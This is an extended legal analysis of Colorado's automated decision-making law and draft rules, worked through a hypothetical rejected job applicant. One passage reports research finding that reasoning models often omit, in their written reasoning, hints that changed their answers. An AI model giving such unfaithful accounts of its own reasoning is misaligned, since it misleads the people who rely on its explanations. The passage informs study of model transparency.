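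### Whether the rules exceed the statute

SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, argued in its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) that the Department has no authority to require disclosure of inferences, scores, automatic-denial factors or missing information. AFSA took a similar view. It reads the "standards" the legislature authorized for describing a tool's role as broad parameters rather than an itemized list.

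The industry groups also rely on the structure of section 6-1-1704(3). The first message must contain only a description, and a person who wants details can ask for them. Crenshaw and AFSA both argue that reasons, scores and inferences belong in the response to that request.

The statute's list of details for the later stage weakens this argument because it does not include reasons, scores or inferences. It covers the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of data. If the employer can leave the reason out of the first message, Solis has no clear right to obtain it under section 6-1-1704. She might get the score by asking for her personal data, but that right comes from another section.

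The legislature also said it wanted rules to clarify the "specific elements" of these disclosures, so that people receive "meaningful and understandable information". That supports a requirement to give reasons. It supports the requirement to give an exact score less strongly, because an employer could explain the result in words.

AFSA proposed a standard sentence for lenders that would tell applicants only that an automated system had produced scores and assessed their application. An equivalent sentence would tell Solis nothing new except that she had been unsuccessful, because the pre-use notice had already said that a program would score her application.

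SIFMA suggested a compromise that would treat a business as compliant if its disclosure closely resembled one of the draft's sector examples. This would help small firms, but the examples are less detailed than the rule they illustrate. In one, an employer tells a software developer that it denied her a promotion because of her performance evaluations and technical assessment, but gives no figures. A similar letter to Solis would name "experience and skills" and leave out the 61.

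The cost of compliance is a fair concern for firms that make few covered decisions. One AFSA member estimated that preparing for the rules on adverse employment decisions would take four to six months and cost more than $200,000, although it makes only 10 to 15 such decisions a year. That is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year. Most of the work would presumably not recur. A firm that makes so few decisions could also have a manager write each letter, or could make the decisions without the tool.

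### Finding the principal reason

The August draft requires the employer to describe the "principal reason(s)" for the rejection but does not explain how to identify them. In Denver, which reasons count as principal depends on the baseline against which the employer measures Solis's score.

The tool awards up to 35 points for experience, 40 for skills and 25 for education. Solis received 12, 31 and 18, for a total of 61. The tenth-ranked applicant, the last to get an interview, received 19, 40 and 19, for a total of 78.

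| Factor | Solis | Full marks | Shortfall from full marks | Tenth-ranked applicant | Shortfall from tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 12 | 35 | **23** | 19 | 7 |
| Skills | 31 | 40 | 9 | 40 | **9** |
| Education | 18 | 25 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 61 | 100 | 39 | 78 | 17 |

The principal reason is experience if Solis's scores are compared with full marks, but skills if they are compared with the tenth-ranked applicant's. It could be education if they are compared with the average applicant's. For example, if the average applicant received 14 for experience, 27 for skills and 21 for education, Solis would be two points below average on experience, four above on skills and three below on education.

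All of these calculations are correct, but each has a weakness. Full marks may be an unrealistic standard. If nobody in the pool received more than 20 points for experience, a shortfall of 23 reflects the scale more than it reflects Solis. The comparison with the tenth-ranked applicant explains more directly why Solis lost, but it depends heavily on one person. If that applicant had earned the same 78 points with 33 for experience, 26 for skills and 19 for education, Solis's largest shortfall would have been in experience, at 21 points. The employer could reduce this effect by comparing Solis with the average of all ten people it interviewed.

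The largest shortfall also does not show what would have changed the result. If Solis had received full marks for skills, her total would have been 70, eight points too low. If she had matched the tenth-ranked applicant on both skills and experience, her total would have been 77, one point too low. Experience is the only factor that could have got her an interview by itself, because 30 points instead of 12 would have raised her total to 79.

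Federal credit law has not settled the question either. The official commentary on its notices allows lenders to compare a rejected applicant with those who barely passed or with all applicants. Comparing Solis with the tenth-ranked applicant would identify skills as the reason for the rejection, while comparing Solis with the whole pool would identify education.

An employer could also choose the baseline that makes skills the principal reason in order to avoid questions about the tool's known weakness with job titles like Solis's "fleet coordinator". It could do this without stating anything false. The draft's ban on misleading statements may prevent this, but an employer would be safer choosing one baseline in advance and using it for everyone.

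In this case, the employer should give both experience and skills as reasons and include the points Solis lost on each, so she can see where she lost the most. The draft allows several principal reasons.

### A disclosure for Solis

The Denver employer could send her this message by email and through its applicant portal:

> **We did not select you for an interview for the dispatcher job.** We made this decision on 8 March 2027. A computer program scored all 87 applications to choose whom to interview, and yours scored 61 out of 100. A recruiter read only the ten highest-scoring applications, which all scored 78 or more, so nobody read yours. The program used the jobs, skills and education on your résumé. The main reasons for your score were your experience and skills results. You received 12 of 35 points for experience because the program gave little credit for your four years as a fleet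 coordinator, a title it did not classify as dispatching work. You received 31 of 40 points for skills because the program did not find two skills from the job description on your résumé, dispatch software and federal rules on drivers' hours. You received 18 of 25 points for education. You can ask for the personal data we used and have factual errors corrected. You can also ask for a review by a trained person who can change the decision, where this is commercially reasonable. You can use these rights through the link "My application and my rights" or by calling 303-555-0142. You can also use the link to find out the program's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used.

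The statute requires the employer to tell the candidate the decision, describe the program's role, and explain how to get more information and what her rights are. The August draft adds the score, the reasons and the data behind them. It also allows businesses to give extra information that helps people compare themselves with others, so the employer chooses to include the lowest successful score, 78.

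The employer's lawyers would probably object to "Nobody read yours." They could delete that sentence, because the one before it already explains the recruiter's role, but under the draft they could not delete both sentences.

The line about the job title will be the most useful to Solis. The statute excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correction, so she cannot correct a score, but she can explain to a reviewer what a fleet coordinator does.

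### Tools that an employer cannot explain

The Denver employer can write this message only if the vendor can tell it why the tool gave 12 points for experience. Under the August draft, a deployer fails to comply if it cannot explain how the tool materially influenced the decision, explain how the tool used the person's data, or accurately explain the principal reasons for the tool's influence.

Fisher Phillips advised employers that, under this rule, they could not use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if its vendor could not supply the principal reasons for an individual output. Crenshaw called the rule an "explainability mandate" and argued that it would in effect ban any system that cannot produce individual explanations.

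Both descriptions are fair, but some parts of the rule are closer to the statute than others. The statute requires a description of the tool's role in the decision, which an employer cannot provide without knowing how the tool influenced the decision. But an employer can know exactly how it used a score of 61 without knowing where the number came from. To require the reasons for the score, the Department has to rely on the legislature's wish for "meaningful" information. The Department can also point out that an employer offering meaningful human review will need the principal factors behind an output anyway.

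If the Denver tool gave three points for each year of experience, the vendor could explain a score by showing the arithmetic. If a language model reads each résumé and assigns the points, nobody can read the reason directly from the program. The vendor then has to use an explanation method, a separate calculation that estimates how much each feature of the résumé contributed to the score.

Two sound methods can explain the same score differently. Suppose a tool deducts a total of 20 points if a résumé has an unfamiliar job title, a gap in employment, or both, and an applicant's résumé has both. One method changes a single feature at a time. Changing only the title leaves the score the same, and so does removing only the gap, so neither feature appears to matter. Another method, based on Shapley values, adds the features in every possible order and averages their effects. The first feature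 added lowers the score by 20 points and the second has no further effect, so each averages 10 points. An employer would therefore find two reasons for the lost points using Shapley values, but none using the first method.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna, Han and colleagues, documents such disagreements in practice. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 said they often encountered conflicting explanations. The researchers also compared six widely used explanation methods on data that included criminal-justice and credit records. The methods often differed on which features mattered most and how to rank them.

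An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its output. This is a particular risk when a vendor asks a language model to explain its own score. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested two models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and choosing an answer is a different task from scoring a résumé, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a model's own account as proof of why it gave a score.

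The draft requires an accurate explanation but does not specify a method or a test of accuracy. The vendor could test an explanation by replacing "fleet coordinator" with "dispatcher" in the résumé, leaving everything else the same, and scoring it again. If the points for experience rose from 12 to 30, the employer would have direct evidence that the title had kept Solis from getting an interview. A rise of two or three points would show very little because, according to the vendor's documents, rewording a résumé can move the score by four. The test can miss combined effects like the single 20-point deduction, so the vendor should sometimes change two features together.

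### Naming the sources of data

If the tool used only Solis's résumé, the employer can easily name the source. The dispute is about tools that draw on data from elsewhere. Suppose the vendor added an employment history from a data broker, which copied it from an old profile on a job site. Under the August draft, the employer would have to name both the broker and the job site, either immediately if Solis followed a link or within ten business days if she asked by email or post.

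SIFMA replied that financial firms receive data from credit bureaus, fraud-detection vendors, affiliates, public records and their own systems, and may be unable to name every source. It asked for permission to disclose categories of sources instead when tracing is not feasible or would create security, fraud, proprietary or legal concerns. The Chamber's proposal is broader and would let every deployer disclose categories in every case.

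Crenshaw also argued in October that the word "categories" in the statute's phrase "types, categories, and sources of personal data" would be unnecessary if a business had to name every source. But "categories" refers to categories of data, such as credit scores or criminal records, so the word still has a purpose if a business must name its sources. The text does not settle whether a business can identify a source only as "a data broker".

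Naming the source of a record is useful because an error in it can reach other employers. If the job-site profile wrongly shows that Solis left her dispatching job after four months, correcting the Denver employer's copy will not stop the next employer from buying the same incorrect record. She needs to know where the record came from so she can ask for it to be corrected there.

As a fallback, the Chamber proposed requiring a deployer to name only the source that gave it the information directly. This would solve the tracing problem but often make the disclosure useless. The Denver employer would have to name only its vendor, and the statute already entitles Solis to ask who developed the tool. The disclosure would not identify the broker or the job site.

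The objection to upstream tracing is much stronger when a vendor or broker refuses to answer, because presuming that the employer knows the sources does not give it the missing names. A workable rule would require the employer to ask its vendor for the names and pass on any it receives. If the vendor did not answer, the employer would have to tell Solis so. Larger employers could also require vendors by contract to provide the names, though a small trucking company may have little power to do that.

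The employer could put the suppliers' names on a page that only the rejected applicant can open. This would reduce the security risk of a public list, which also worried Crenshaw. The August draft accepts a personalized link for requests to exercise consumer rights and lets businesses use the same website for additional information.

Crenshaw also asked for 30 days to answer requests instead of ten business days, and noted that California allows 45 calendar days. If a tool uses the same sources for everyone, the employer can write one page in advance and send it to all 77 people. The ten-business-day deadline is harder to meet when the sources differ from person to person.

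### What the employer may withhold

Section 6-1-1704(5) allows a deployer to withhold trade secrets and information protected by state or federal law, but the deployer must notify the person that it has done so. The August draft repeats this rule and does not require the employer to cite its legal authority for withholding information, although a developer must.

SIFMA argues that scores, together with the profiles, inferences and inputs behind them, could reveal how a model works. How much they reveal depends on the model. If the program simply adds up weighted inputs, the 77 rejected applicants could in principle pool their scores and work out as many as 77 weights, provided they knew how the program turned résumés into inputs. A large model has far too many parameters for this, although its users might still learn which changes raise a score.

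That risk matters more to a bank than to the Denver employer. Someone who learns how to avoid a fraud alert can steal money, whereas an applicant who learns that the tool looks for "dispatch software" may list a skill she already has. She could also lie about having it, but an interviewer can check.

Trade-secret protection creates a problem when the vendor refuses to give the employer any reasons. Under the August draft, the employer would fail to comply because it could not explain the score. The vendor's duties under the draft let it keep only the formula private, so even if the reasons are claimed as a trade secret, the vendor should still report that the tool gave little credit for a particular job title.

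The Denver employer could therefore write to Solis: "We have left out the program's scoring formula because it is a trade secret of the company that made the program." It should still give her the score of 61 and the main reasons for it. Saying only that "our selection methods are confidential" would withhold much more than the formula, and the employer would struggle to show that all of it was secret.

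## Access to personal data and correction of errors

Renata Solis knows from the Denver employer's message that she scored 61 and received 12 of 35 points for experience, but she does not know how many years of experience the program recorded. Her résumé shows seven years, three as a dispatcher and four as a fleet coordinator, but the program recorded only two. It missed one year because it misread a date and the other four because it did not recognize the fleet coordinator title. Section 6-1-1705 gives her a way to have such errors corrected, but it is less clear about whether she may see the data first.

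### Rights borrowed from the Colorado Privacy Act

After an adverse outcome, a person can ask the deployer how to request the personal data behind the decision and how to correct it. The right to correction covers data that is "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate". "Materially inaccurate" could cover a record that is true but misleading, such as one that lists an eviction case but omits that the court dismissed it.

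The statute's literal text entitles Solis only to instructions. The employer's duty to act on her request comes from the words "consistent with section 6-1-1306", which refer to the section of the Colorado Privacy Act on people's rights over their data. That act lets Colorado residents see, correct, delete and download the data a business holds about them, and opt out of some uses of it, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Data Privacy*. SB 26-189 does not incorporate the rights to delete data or opt out.

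In pre-rulemaking comments to the Department of Law, the privacy nonprofit FPF (2026) compared the right to correction in SB 26-189 with the one in the Privacy Act. The SB 26-189 right applies to every deployer, even one that is not a "controller" with duties under the Privacy Act. But a person can use it only after an adverse outcome, whereas she can use the Privacy Act's right as soon as a business processes her data. If the Privacy Act covers a landlord, a would-be tenant could therefore correct her rental history before the landlord decides. Solis can request a correction only after being rejected, because the Privacy Act excludes job applicants.

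### Correction without a clear right of access

If the legislature had only borrowed the Privacy Act's rights, the same exclusion would have kept applicants and employees from using the new right. Subsection (1)(b) therefore sets aside the exclusion and three exemptions for particular kinds of data, including employment records. It does so only for "the right to request correction" and does not mention the right to request data.

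An employer could argue that Solis may correct her data but not see it, because subsection (1)(b) lifts the Privacy Act's exclusion of job applicants only for the right of correction. The legislature evidently thought it had to lift the exclusion, even though SB 26-189's own definition of a consumer includes job applicants. On this argument, that definition alone does not give her the Privacy Act's rights.

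The opposite reading is better, though not certain. Under subsection (1)(a), any consumer who has had an adverse outcome is entitled to instructions for "requesting personal data". On the employer's reading, Solis could insist on instructions for a request that the employer could refuse. The right to correction would also lose much of its value. EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay (2026) point out in their pre-rulemaking comments that people cannot know whether to use that right without access to "the specific personal data" behind the decision.

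The Colorado Department of Law adopted the broader reading in its August draft, which gives every consumer a right to the data and makes no exception for job applicants. The Colorado Attorney General also summarizes the law as a right to "request and correct" data. The October draft kept a rule on access, and Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objected to how much data it covers but not to applicants having the right. The legislature ordered the Attorney General to "clarify and implement" this section, which gives the Attorney General a good basis for resolving an ambiguity by rule. However, if a court found that the statute unambiguously withholds the right from applicants, a rule could not grant it.

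Even without access to her data, Solis could write: "I have seven years of dispatching experience. Please correct any record that shows less." The employer would have to check its records, and its answer would probably reveal the error. Solis can do this because she knows her own work history, but a person whose score depends on a data broker's record may not know what to dispute.

### Making a request

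The Attorney General's draft rules contain most of the procedure for access and correction. These provisions were in Rule 7 of the August draft and moved to Rule 8 in October, so employers should check the details below against the adopted text.

Under the August draft, the employer must put a clearly labelled link to the instructions in its adverse-outcome disclosure and give a postal address or toll-free number. If Solis phones or writes for the instructions, the employer must provide them within 24 hours. That is tight for a small company that receives a letter on a Friday, though a recorded message could answer phone requests.

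The employer must offer at least two ways to submit a request, including an online one if it has a website or app. People must be able to submit requests at any hour, and someone who knows how to handle them must check regularly for new ones. The employer may require Solis to log in to an account she already has but may not make her open a new one.

The employer must also check that the request comes from Solis, since an impostor could use her work history. The draft requires a "commercially reasonable" method, judged by how sensitive the data is, how much harm a wrong disclosure could do, and what the check costs. Where possible, the employer should use information it already has. A login to the applicant portal, followed by a code sent to the email address on her application, would probably be enough. If the employer wants a notarized statement, it must pay for the notarization.

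An employer that cannot confirm a requester's identity may refuse the request, but must describe how it tried to confirm it and explain how the requester can fix the problem. Whenever an employer refuses a request, it must give its reasons and explain how to appeal. The appeal goes to the employer itself under the Privacy Act's procedure.

The draft bans fees for identity checks but does not address fees for the data. Under the Privacy Act, as published by FindLaw, a business must answer the first request free of charge but may charge for another within twelve months. If Solis applied to the same employer again in the autumn and was rejected again, the employer could argue that this rule lets it charge for her second request. The argument is weak if that request concerns a new decision, because SB 26-189 gives her a new right after each adverse outcome.

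### How long it takes

Suppose the employer sends its disclosure on 7 April 2027, the last permitted day, and Solis asks for her data at once.

| Step | Time allowed | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, if she asks by phone | 24 hours | 8 April |
| List of third parties that hold data the employer lacks (October draft) | 15 days | 22 April |
| Her personal data | 45 days | 22 May |
| Answer to a correction request she makes on 22 May | 45 days | 6 July |

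The last date is 120 days after the rejection, and by then the employer has probably filled the job. Solis could save 45 days by asking for the data and the correction together, since her résumé already shows the right figure.

The process could also take longer, because the Privacy Act lets a business extend the 45 days by another 45 if it explains the delay. The August draft mentions no extension and requires an answer "in any event" within 45 days, but an employer could claim an extension because the statute calls for a process consistent with the Privacy Act. Two extensions would move the last date to 4 October.

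AFSA, the consumer lenders' association, credited the draft with matching California's privacy law, which says a business must acknowledge a request within ten days and answer it within 45. In the August draft, however, the ten-day acknowledgement applies only to requests for human review, so an applicant who asks for her data might hear nothing for six weeks.

The August draft also requires a deployer to suspend the adverse outcome "where possible" while it corrects the data. A landlord can let a tenant stay in her apartment in the meantime. The Denver employer could keep one interview slot open for a week or two, but would reasonably say that it cannot run a trucking business for months without a dispatcher.

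### Data that someone else holds

The scoring vendor, not the employer, may hold the record of two years. The Privacy Act's rule on access, *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-4.04*, requires a business to hand over data that its processors (companies that handle data on its behalf) obtained from it. If the same approach applies here, the Denver employer has to get the record from its vendor and cannot tell Solis to ask the vendor for it.

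The October draft covers data that the deployer does not possess or control, such as a data broker's original file. According to Crenshaw, the deployer has 15 days to give the person a list of every third party that possesses or controls the data, the categories each one holds, and instructions for exercising her rights with each. Crenshaw argued that no deployer can track this across all its upstream vendors in that time. The Chamber again wants deployers to have 45 days and to name only their direct supplier.

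The objection to "every third party" is sound if the phrase means what it appears to mean. A broker may have sold the same record to hundreds of companies, and the Denver employer cannot find out which ones. A duty limited to the companies that supplied the record, directly or indirectly, would be easier to meet and would still let Solis trace an error to its origin.

The argument for more time is weaker. If the employer takes 15 days to name the broker and the broker takes 45 to answer, Solis waits 60 days, or 90 under the Chamber's proposal. An employer that uses the same suppliers for every applicant can also prepare the list in advance.

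The statute's own definition of personal data may be a more important limit. SB 26-189 uses the Privacy Act's definition, which, as FPF notes, excludes publicly available information. A landlord could argue that a mistaken court record is public, and that the tenant therefore has no right under this law to see or correct the landlord's copy. The August draft supports the tenant because it lists courts and social media companies among the sources of personal data, but it does not address the exclusion directly.

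### Scores that the employer must show but need not correct

Under SB 26-189, deployers do not have to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The law does not define "protected evaluations", so an employer might try to apply the term to any assessment it regards as confidential.

Both drafts still treat such outputs as personal data that the person may see. The August draft requires the deployer to provide the final rank, score, classification, recommendation, prediction or other inference about the person, along with all the personal information that went into the tool. The October draft added profiles to the list and confirmed that scores and predictions are exempt from correction. An employer would have to treat the items in a file like Solis's, with an invented prediction added, roughly as follows.

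| Item in the file | Must the employer show it? | Must the employer correct it if it is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatching experience: 2 years | Yes | Yes |
| Fleet coordinator: "not dispatching work" | Yes | Probably |
| Experience points: 12 of 35 | Yes | No |
| Total score: 61 | Yes | No |
| Prediction: "likely to leave within a year" | Yes | No |

Crenshaw objected, much as SIFMA had, that disclosing these outputs could cause competitive harm and help people reverse-engineer risk, credit or fraud models. He contrasted the outputs with "the underlying input data", which suggests that the Chamber would accept disclosure of the inputs. But the change the Chamber requested would require disclosure of only the categories of data that produced a score. Solis would learn that the program used her "employment history", but not that it had recorded two years. She can already get the categories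 by asking for them under section 6-1-1704.

An argument that EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay made in July, before either draft existed, counts against that proposal. They wrote that a disclosure too vague to act on can be as useless as none at all. This is a strong argument for showing the inputs, but a less direct one for showing scores, since nobody has a right to correct a score.

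Even if a person cannot correct a score, she can use it to see which errors in her data could have changed the outcome. Solis was 17 points short of an interview, and she lost 23 points on experience and 7 on education. Only an error about her experience could have kept her from an interview by itself. Without these figures, she might spend weeks correcting her education record by proving that she had finished a training course.

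The statute also gives the Department some support, because there would be little reason to excuse deployers from correcting scores if scores were not personal data. The Department's approach predates this law, since the Privacy Act's rule on access already includes inferences and final profiling decisions. California's rules also let people obtain a tool's output. They do not mention correction, according to Zweifel-Keegan, although the state's privacy law has a general right to it.

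The Chamber's concern about fraud is more serious, but the act's exception for legally required fraud-prevention programs already covers part of it. Trade secrets are less clearly protected, because the sentence that lets deployers withhold them applies to "this section", meaning section 6-1-1704, and section 6-1-1705 has no equivalent. The omission may be an oversight, and it should rarely matter for a single number like 61.

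### Correcting two years to seven

Under the August draft, the employer must correct the data in its existing systems. It may ask Solis for documents if it needs them to decide who is right, but it must explain why and may use them only for that purpose.

If the data came from someone other than the person and the deployer has no documents to support it, the person's own statement that the data is wrong is enough. That would help Solis if a broker had wrongly reported that she left a job after four months. The draft does not specify whether the broker's own file counts as a supporting document, and if it does, the provision will seldom help anyone. The provision does not apply to the two years, because the program took them from the résumé that Solis sent, but that résumé proves that the program misread a date.

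The employer could accept that correction but dispute the other four years, arguing that whether a fleet coordinator does dispatching work is a matter of opinion. The dispute would decide whether Solis gets an interview. With seven years instead of two, she would receive 30 points for experience instead of 12, and her total would be 79. If each of the five missing years is worth the same, restoring only one would add 3.6 points and bring her total to about 65.

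Solis has the better argument. The legislature included "classifications" in its list of outputs a tool can produce, but left them out of its list of things a deployer does not have to correct. Her duties at work are also a question of fact, which old shift rosters or a letter from her former employer could settle.

### Whether the employer must run the score again

With all five missing years counted, Solis would have scored one point higher than the tenth-ranked applicant. However, the statute does not expressly require the employer to recalculate the score. The employer could correct the record from two years to seven, leave the score at 61, and say that it had complied with the right to correction.

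The August draft closes this gap through the separate right to reconsideration. A person who corrects her data may ask the deployer to reconsider the decision, and the deployer must send her the result. The draft defines reconsideration as repeating the decision-making process with the correct data. In Denver the process starts with the score, so the employer would have to produce a new one. Solis has to ask for this, and the statute requires reconsideration only so far as it is commercially reasonable. Employers should check whether the adopted rules keep the draft's definition of reconsideration.

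An employer might reply that the Department cannot require a new score. The exemption for scores applies to all of subsection (1)(a), which includes reconsideration as well as correction. But rerunning the program with the right facts does not correct the original score of 61, which remains an accurate record of what the program produced from the wrong facts. The exemption more plausibly protects the employer's judgment about how many points experience is worth. It prevents Solis from insisting that seven years deserve 35 points instead of 30, but she is asking only for the 30 points that the employer's system gives to anyone with seven years.

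The way the employer does the second run could decide the result. According to the vendor's documents, rewording a résumé can move a score by four points, and Solis's margin is one point. The employer should change only the years in her inputs, if the tool allows it. It should also use the version that scored the other 86 applicants. If the vendor had since switched to a model that scores everyone three points lower, Solis would receive 76 and lose to an applicant who scored 78 on the old version.

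## Human review and reconsideration

Correcting Renata Solis's record will get her an interview only if the program then scores it sensibly. Under section 6-1-1705, she can also ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of her rejection, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer would be the first person to read her application, because the Denver recruiter never opened it.

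### What makes a review meaningful

SB 26-189 lets the employer choose the reviewer but sets five conditions. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, so a customer-service agent who can only forward a complaint to the recruiter does not qualify. Since the employer refused Solis an interview, the reviewer must be able to give her one but need not be able to hire her.

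The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence", which the statute does not define. For Solis, this should at least include the résumé itself. The program's record of that résumé shows two years of dispatching experience instead of seven, and a reviewer who checked only the record would conclude that 12 points out of 35 was correct.

The statute requires training but does not specify how much or in what, so an employer might try to comply with an hour-long video. It also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". A reviewer who reads the whole file and still prefers the ten people already chosen has not defaulted to the score. But Solis would get the same rejection from a reviewer who had, and she could tell which had happened only from the reviewer's reasons.

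Finally, the reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, input categories and principal factors. The vendor supplies most of this information, including the warning about unusual job titles.

The statute sets no deadline for the review and does not require the employer to give reasons. It also does not prohibit the recruiter who rejected Solis from reviewing that decision.

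### What the rules add

The Colorado Department of Law dealt with these omissions in Rule 7.7 of its August draft.

| Matter | Statute | August draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Anyone the deployer designates who has the authority and training | Whenever feasible, someone who did not make the decision and is not a subordinate of the person who did |
| Expertise | Training to conduct the review | Also subject knowledge in proportion to the harm, and training in objectivity and in what the tool considers |
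| Pressure on the reviewer | No rule | No steering by upper management; protection from retaliation |
| Use of software | No defaulting to the output | ADMT may not assist in the review |
| The person's own evidence | Relevant, available primary evidence | The request form must let the person explain the request, dispute specific information and add evidence |
| Deadlines | No rule | Confirm the request within 10 days; finish and respond within 45 |
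| Effect of a request | No rule | Suspend the adverse outcome where possible |
| Answer | No rule | The result, the type of review, the factors considered, and reasons specific to the evidence |
| Records | Whatever is reasonably necessary to show compliance | Reviewer's identity, authority and training; times; evidence; access to facts about the tool; result; written justification |

The October draft moved these provisions to Rule 8.7. According to Staney, the adopted rules keep both deadlines and the provision that AI "may not assist" in the review. Employers should check the other rows against the adopted text.

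The August wording of that ban covers only ADMT, a term that excludes much ordinary office software. The reviewer can still look at the score, because the statute requires the reviewer to understand what produced it. The ban's most likely purpose is to stop an employer from answering Solis with the output of a second program.

The independence rule needs its exception for cases where independence is not feasible, such as when the owner of a small trucking company screens the applicants himself and everyone else in the company is his subordinate. The Denver employer could more easily use its dispatch manager as the reviewer, because he or she knows the work and did not decide whom to interview.

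The rule against steering probably lets managers set the criteria but not press for a particular result. Read literally, the rule would be too broad, because it would also stop managers from telling the reviewer what the job requires.

The August draft also distinguishes two types of review. If a request suggests that the tool malfunctioned, the employer may fix the tool and repeat the process. If the tool used the wrong factors, lacked important information or was applied to an atypical case, the reviewer would probably have to read the person's additional evidence.

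Solis needs both. The misread date is a malfunction, but correcting it would raise her score only to about 65. The program's treatment of "fleet coordinator" is a fault in the factors it considers, and an employer that handled her request as purely technical would reject her again.

One of the draft's examples could encourage employers to do that. In it, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer finds that the tool worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. The draft requires nothing more. That makes sense when a tool applies one cutoff to one number. But the Denver employer could likewise argue that its program worked as designed when it gave fleet coordinators little credit. That argument should fail, because accepting it would let the reviewer leave the primary evidence unread.

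### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

The statute does not define this limit. The August draft lists seven factors and makes none of them decisive:

- the type of review required;
- the magnitude of the harm;
- whether the outcome is reversible;
- the value of reviewing the primary evidence;
- the deployer's size and capacity;
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review;
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

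A deployer that refuses a review must prove with specific evidence that the review would not be commercially reasonable. The adopted rules apparently still contain guidance on this, because a legal commentary that Staney links to has "commercial reasonableness roadmap" in its title.

Ogletree Deakins asked whether an employer that rejected hundreds or thousands of applicants would have to reconsider every decision, and whether individual review would be reasonable for just fifteen people. The statute partly resolves this by requiring a review only for people who request one, so the number of requests matters more than the number of rejections.

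The words "to the extent" also suggest that cost can reduce a review without eliminating it. If comparing Solis with all ten people interviewed would take too long, the employer could still have someone read her résumé. This reading of the phrase gives some support for varying the level of review by decision, which the firm also asked about.

The August draft presumes that review is commercially reasonable when the harm is "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". Deployers already have the burden of proof in every case, so the presumption mainly limits what they can argue. They must show that review is technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome; showing that it would be expensive is not enough.

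In the draft's example, a property manager relies on a tool and declines to renew a low-income tenant's lease. The tool counted violations of the rental agreement without recording that investigations had found her not at fault. The presumption applies, and the reviewer has to consider her proof. The example treats the loss of the lease as sufficient, with no discussion of whether it is irreversible, so the presumption may be easier to trigger than its wording suggests.

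SIFMA asked the Department to limit basic human needs to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to confirm that the term does not extend to lending. Excluding lending is sensible for a store card but harder to justify for a loan that would prevent a foreclosure, since a borrower who is refused could lose her home.

SIFMA's list does not include jobs, but Solis has a strong case without the presumption. Losing a chance at a job is a considerable harm, and the employer could reverse the decision while the job was open. Her résumé is also worth reviewing because nobody has read it.

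### What review would cost

The hours below are illustrative. The number of rejected applicants in Denver is fixed at 77, but the share who ask for review and the time each review takes are assumptions.

A short review might take 45 minutes. The reviewer would compare the résumé with the program's record, make a decision, write down the reasons and complete the paperwork. A full review might take two hours, because the reviewer would also study new evidence and compare the applicant with the people interviewed.

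| Share who ask | Number of reviews | Total for short reviews | Total for full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 3 hours | 8 hours |
| 20% | 15 | 11 hours | 30 hours |
| 50% | 39 | 29 hours | 78 hours |

At an assumed labor cost of $45 an hour, fifteen full reviews would cost $1,350. The employer might also spend 12 hours initially training a reviewer and preparing forms. A mid-sized employer would find it hard to call this commercially unreasonable.

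Reading the 77 files before rejecting anyone would take about five hours at four minutes each, less time than three full reviews. The Denver employer might save money by having the recruiter read every file before looking at the scores, and the law might then not cover its use of the tool at all. A four-minute reading is not thorough, but the recruiter would probably notice four years of relevant work.

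The calculation is different for a large employer. If it rejects 5,000 people and 5% ask for review, it has 250 reviews to do. The tool saved it about 330 hours of reading. Short reviews would use about 190 of those hours, but full reviews would take 500 and cancel the saving. The employer could reduce the work by grouping requests with the same cause. For example, a fault in how the tool reads job titles has to be fixed only once.

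Lenders are more worried about setting up the review process than about any single review. AFSA (2026) warned that businesses might have as little as two months between the requirements being settled and the law taking effect, and that a review function needs qualified staff, training, access to evidence, and systems to track and document its work. SIFMA asked for permission to handle requests centrally instead of product by product. A central team would be cheaper and more independent of the original decision-makers, but its members would still need to understand the decisions they review, and a mortgage specialist may not be qualified to review decisions about dispatchers.

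### The Chamber's objection

In October, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw argued that Rule 8.7 was more prescriptive than the statute. He said the statute requires only that the reviewer be trained and have authority to override the decision. His account omits three of the five statutory conditions: considering primary evidence, not defaulting to the tool's output, and having enough information about the tool.

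Even so, he is right that parts of the rule go beyond the statute's words. The statute does not require an independent reviewer, an acknowledgement within ten days or written reasons. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) similarly states in its subtitle that the August draft creates "more operational work than the statutes suggest".

The Attorney General's mandate to clarify this right supports a deadline, because without one an employer could answer Solis a year later. Written reasons are also easy to defend because they show whether the reviewer considered the evidence. The ban on assistance from ADMT has the weakest basis because the statute prohibits defaulting to "the system output", which is different from using other software to help with the review.

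Suppose the Denver employer followed only the two conditions in Crenshaw's account. It could assign the request to the original recruiter, who has taken a training course and has authority to change the decision. The recruiter could look at the 61 and, three months later, write, "We have reviewed your application, and our decision stands." This would probably violate the statute, but Solis could not tell, and the Attorney General would have little evidence except the recruiter's memory.

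Under the August draft, someone else would normally have to answer within 45 days and discuss the evidence Solis had sent. The record would also show whether the review had lasted only ninety seconds. Thornhill wrote in the comment published by Contestability that a right to human review "needs more than an invitation to appeal" and asked for records of what reviewers considered.

The timestamps in such records show how long a file was open, but not how carefully anyone read it. The draft also states that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". Reversal alone is a poor measure, since a careful reviewer will confirm many correct decisions, some of which a careless reviewer may reverse. An employer could learn more by adding a few files with known errors to the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

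### How often people catch a tool's errors

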